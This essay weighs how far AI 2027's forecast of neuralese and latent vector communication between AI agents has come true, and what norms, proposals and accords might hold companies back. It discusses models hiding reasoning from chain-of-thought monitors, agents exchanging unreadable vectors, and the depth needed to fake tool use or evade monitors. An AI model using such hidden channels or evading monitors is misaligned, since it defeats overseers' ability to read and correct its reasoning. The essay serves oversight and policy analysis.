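*AI 2027* predicted in April 2025, 17 months before the reports about Astra, that neuralese would become worth its training cost by April 2027, but it gave no probability. In a forum discussion after publication, one of its co-authors said the scenario was at about the 20th percentile of their own timeline for artificial general intelligence, which had a median in the early 2030s. That implies about a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence arriving as soon as the scenario describes, but it isn't an estimate for neuralese. The co-author also expected to be wrong about the details of both endings, since each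 depends on many separate events.

In the same discussion, a sceptic called neuralese the scenario's first serious departure from how they understood language models. They thought that recurrence comparable to a human brain's would need a breakthrough at least as big as the transformer, and that companies didn't know how to do it, rather than avoiding it because of training costs. The sceptic said they would change their mind if Coconut, the method from Hao and colleagues, were successfully scaled. Astra's reported loops don't meet that condition, because they repeat layers within a token.

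After the reports, Alexander celebrated a little on Astral Codex Ten, recalling that people had accused the scenario of misleading readers with a hypothetical technology. But he also writes that developers can't yet train a model to loop until it has solved a whole problem, which is close to the sceptic's position. Lunt's 2025 prediction that models will still use a text-based chain of thought at the end of 2027 could still come true, since Astra writes one. Greenblatt warned that the reported design might be the worst development so far for AI safety, but didn't estimate how likely companies are to go further.

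Fabien Roger's test for whether a model relies primarily on text is closer to the subject. But a forecast based on it could miss latent messages, because two ordinary transformers could exchange caches while staying well below the test's limit of 100,000 serial operations.

There are no published odds, but a shared vector bank can't be more likely than latent communication of some kind, because agents that read one another's entries in the bank are communicating in vectors. It is probably much less likely. Two copies on a server can already exchange caches, while a working bank also has to handle many agents writing at once, retrieve the right entries and keep old entries usable when the model changes. *AI 2027* has Agent-3 combine such banks with full recurrence in March 2027, which now looks too early. Limited latent messages between copies inside one company are much easier to imagine,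 and outsiders might not find out about them for some time.

### What could hold companies back by choice

The main restraint is a norm of keeping long reasoning in readable text. Researchers from several leading companies helped create this norm through the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues. The Frontier Model Forum turned the norm into advice for its industry, and suggests that a developer might give up a slight gain in capability that would make the chain of thought much less legible. But the Forum also says other considerations may override its recommendations.

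Another gap in the advice is that a company could follow it fully and still let all its agents communicate in vectors. The advice is for developers to prefer architectures that require a chain of thought for serial reasoning, and an ordinary transformer still requires one when it sends its cache to a copy of itself.

Company commitments are not much firmer. Ammon News' *OpenAI’s new reasoning technique alarms AI safety experts* (2026) reports that Steven Adler spoke of a red line and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz of a "taboo" that OpenAI and Anthropic had fought to establish, but neither term describes a binding rule. Pachocki said that strengthening chain-of-thought monitoring is a core goal of OpenAI's research, but he expects it to get harder. OpenAI has also advertised for help with "preparing for potential losses of Chain-of-Thought monitorability".

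Redwood Research made a more specific proposal on 10 September, which would make opaque designs visible without forbidding them. Each company would publish a policy stating which designs could greatly increase hidden reasoning, what evidence would show that such a design was safe to monitor, and how the company would trade performance against monitorability. Ideally, the policy would also cover features that let agents communicate opaquely. Outside experts would check the company's evidence regularly, perhaps every six months. The proposal covers general-purpose models, both products and internal prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models from six months earlier.

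Sheffield and colleagues suggest that if developers can't avoid deep recurrence, they should at least avoid building swarms of agents that communicate in vectors. Opaque serial depth doesn't capture this danger well, so they propose another measure, the largest amount of computation that can happen without passing through readable text. Suppose each of 1,000 agents does one unit of computation over its whole context. If they write to each other in English, the largest unreadable system is a single agent and the measure is 1. If they exchange vectors, they form one unreadable system and the measure is 1,000, even if opaque serial depth has hardly changed.

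A rule on vector memory would need a similar choice. Sheffield and colleagues count stored vectors towards depth, but think slowly changing memory is less worrying than a tight reasoning loop. They mention an alternative definition that would ignore loops as slow as one step per day or week. A rule using that definition would allow an agent to keep vectors overnight, but not a memory bank like Agent-3's, where entries could pass between agents within minutes.

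People also disagree about how much hidden reasoning is dangerous. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving considers Roger's limit of 100,000 operations a bad definition of neuralese and has suggested something in the hundreds, which the post about Astra takes to mean layers. The post's author doubts that twice GPT-4's depth is enough for a model to plan a reliable way of faking its tool use, but thinks 10 or 20 times might be. The post also cites Joey Yudelson's rough estimate that six to eight times as many layers would double a model's ability to evade monitors in one test. Any limit based on these figures would be partly guesswork.

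### The competitive objection

A company that gives up an efficient technique may fall behind competitors that keep using it. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, warned that OpenAI could massively increase its models' recurrence if it pushed the technique further, and competition is an obvious reason to do so. Mowshowitz says laws may be necessary to prevent a race to the bottom.

Verification could also help, since a company might forgo vector memory and latent messages if it could trust its rivals to do the same. Redwood says outside evaluators could interview employees without seeing a model's architecture, and employees would also have a way to report false claims. This would protect most trade secrets, though a latent channel that only a few engineers knew about would be hard to detect. If vectors turn out to offer little over well-trained text, a company would lose little by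 giving them up.

One commenter on the post about Astra rejects the whole approach, arguing that chain-of-thought monitoring is too brittle a basis for coordination. Another is undecided but points out that continuing to build more capable models with no monitoring at all would clearly be worse. Brittleness is a good reason not to rely only on readable text, but it doesn't justify companies giving up readable text before they have a replacement.

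Governments had not settled the matter by December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on 29 September. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists the accord's four voluntary commitments, which cover internal controls, a team to oversee them, external assessments and a board committee. None of them limits opaque reasoning. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and could use those meetings to agree on a rule about latent messages. A lawsuit already accuses four of them of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow the improvement of their products, so they may first want legal protection, which the Center for AI Safety thinks the accord might provide.

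On 30 November, the leaders of several companies again asked for binding limits. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed mandatory audits, evaluators inside the companies, and government authority to block training or releases. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. No new laws had followed Amodei's first appeal in September. None of the proposals as reported deals specifically with vectors, but an auditor with enough access could look for latent channels.

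David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that small companies can't absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's rules the way large ones can. A narrow rule on latent communication could avoid much of this problem by using Redwood's threshold, which would exempt most small custom models. But the rule would then miss dangerous uses of those models, a risk safety advocates have long pointed out.

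### Where each part of the forecast stands

| Component in *AI 2027* | Evidence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | The Information reported that Astra loops layers, and OpenAI hasn't denied it. Coconut passes vectors from step to step in a small model. | A limited form is reportedly in use. No leading company has disclosed the token-to-token form. |
| Vector memory | Trained caches can replace long documents, and small models can learn simple rules in a fixed-size state. | Research prototypes work. No leading company has disclosed a long-term vector memory. |
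| Shared memory bank | Hardalov and colleagues built a large bank of trained caches, but one central process wrote all of them. | Nobody has publicly demonstrated a bank that many agents write to and read from as they work. |
| Latent messages | Copies of open models can pass on facts almost perfectly. Any advantage over well-trained text is uncertain. | They work in small experiments. No leading company has disclosed using them. |
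| Opacity to weaker models | Versions of one small model often couldn't use each other's caches. Trained translators help with particular tasks, and interpretability tools recover part of the content. | Plausible, but untested on a frontier model that reasons and communicates in vectors. |
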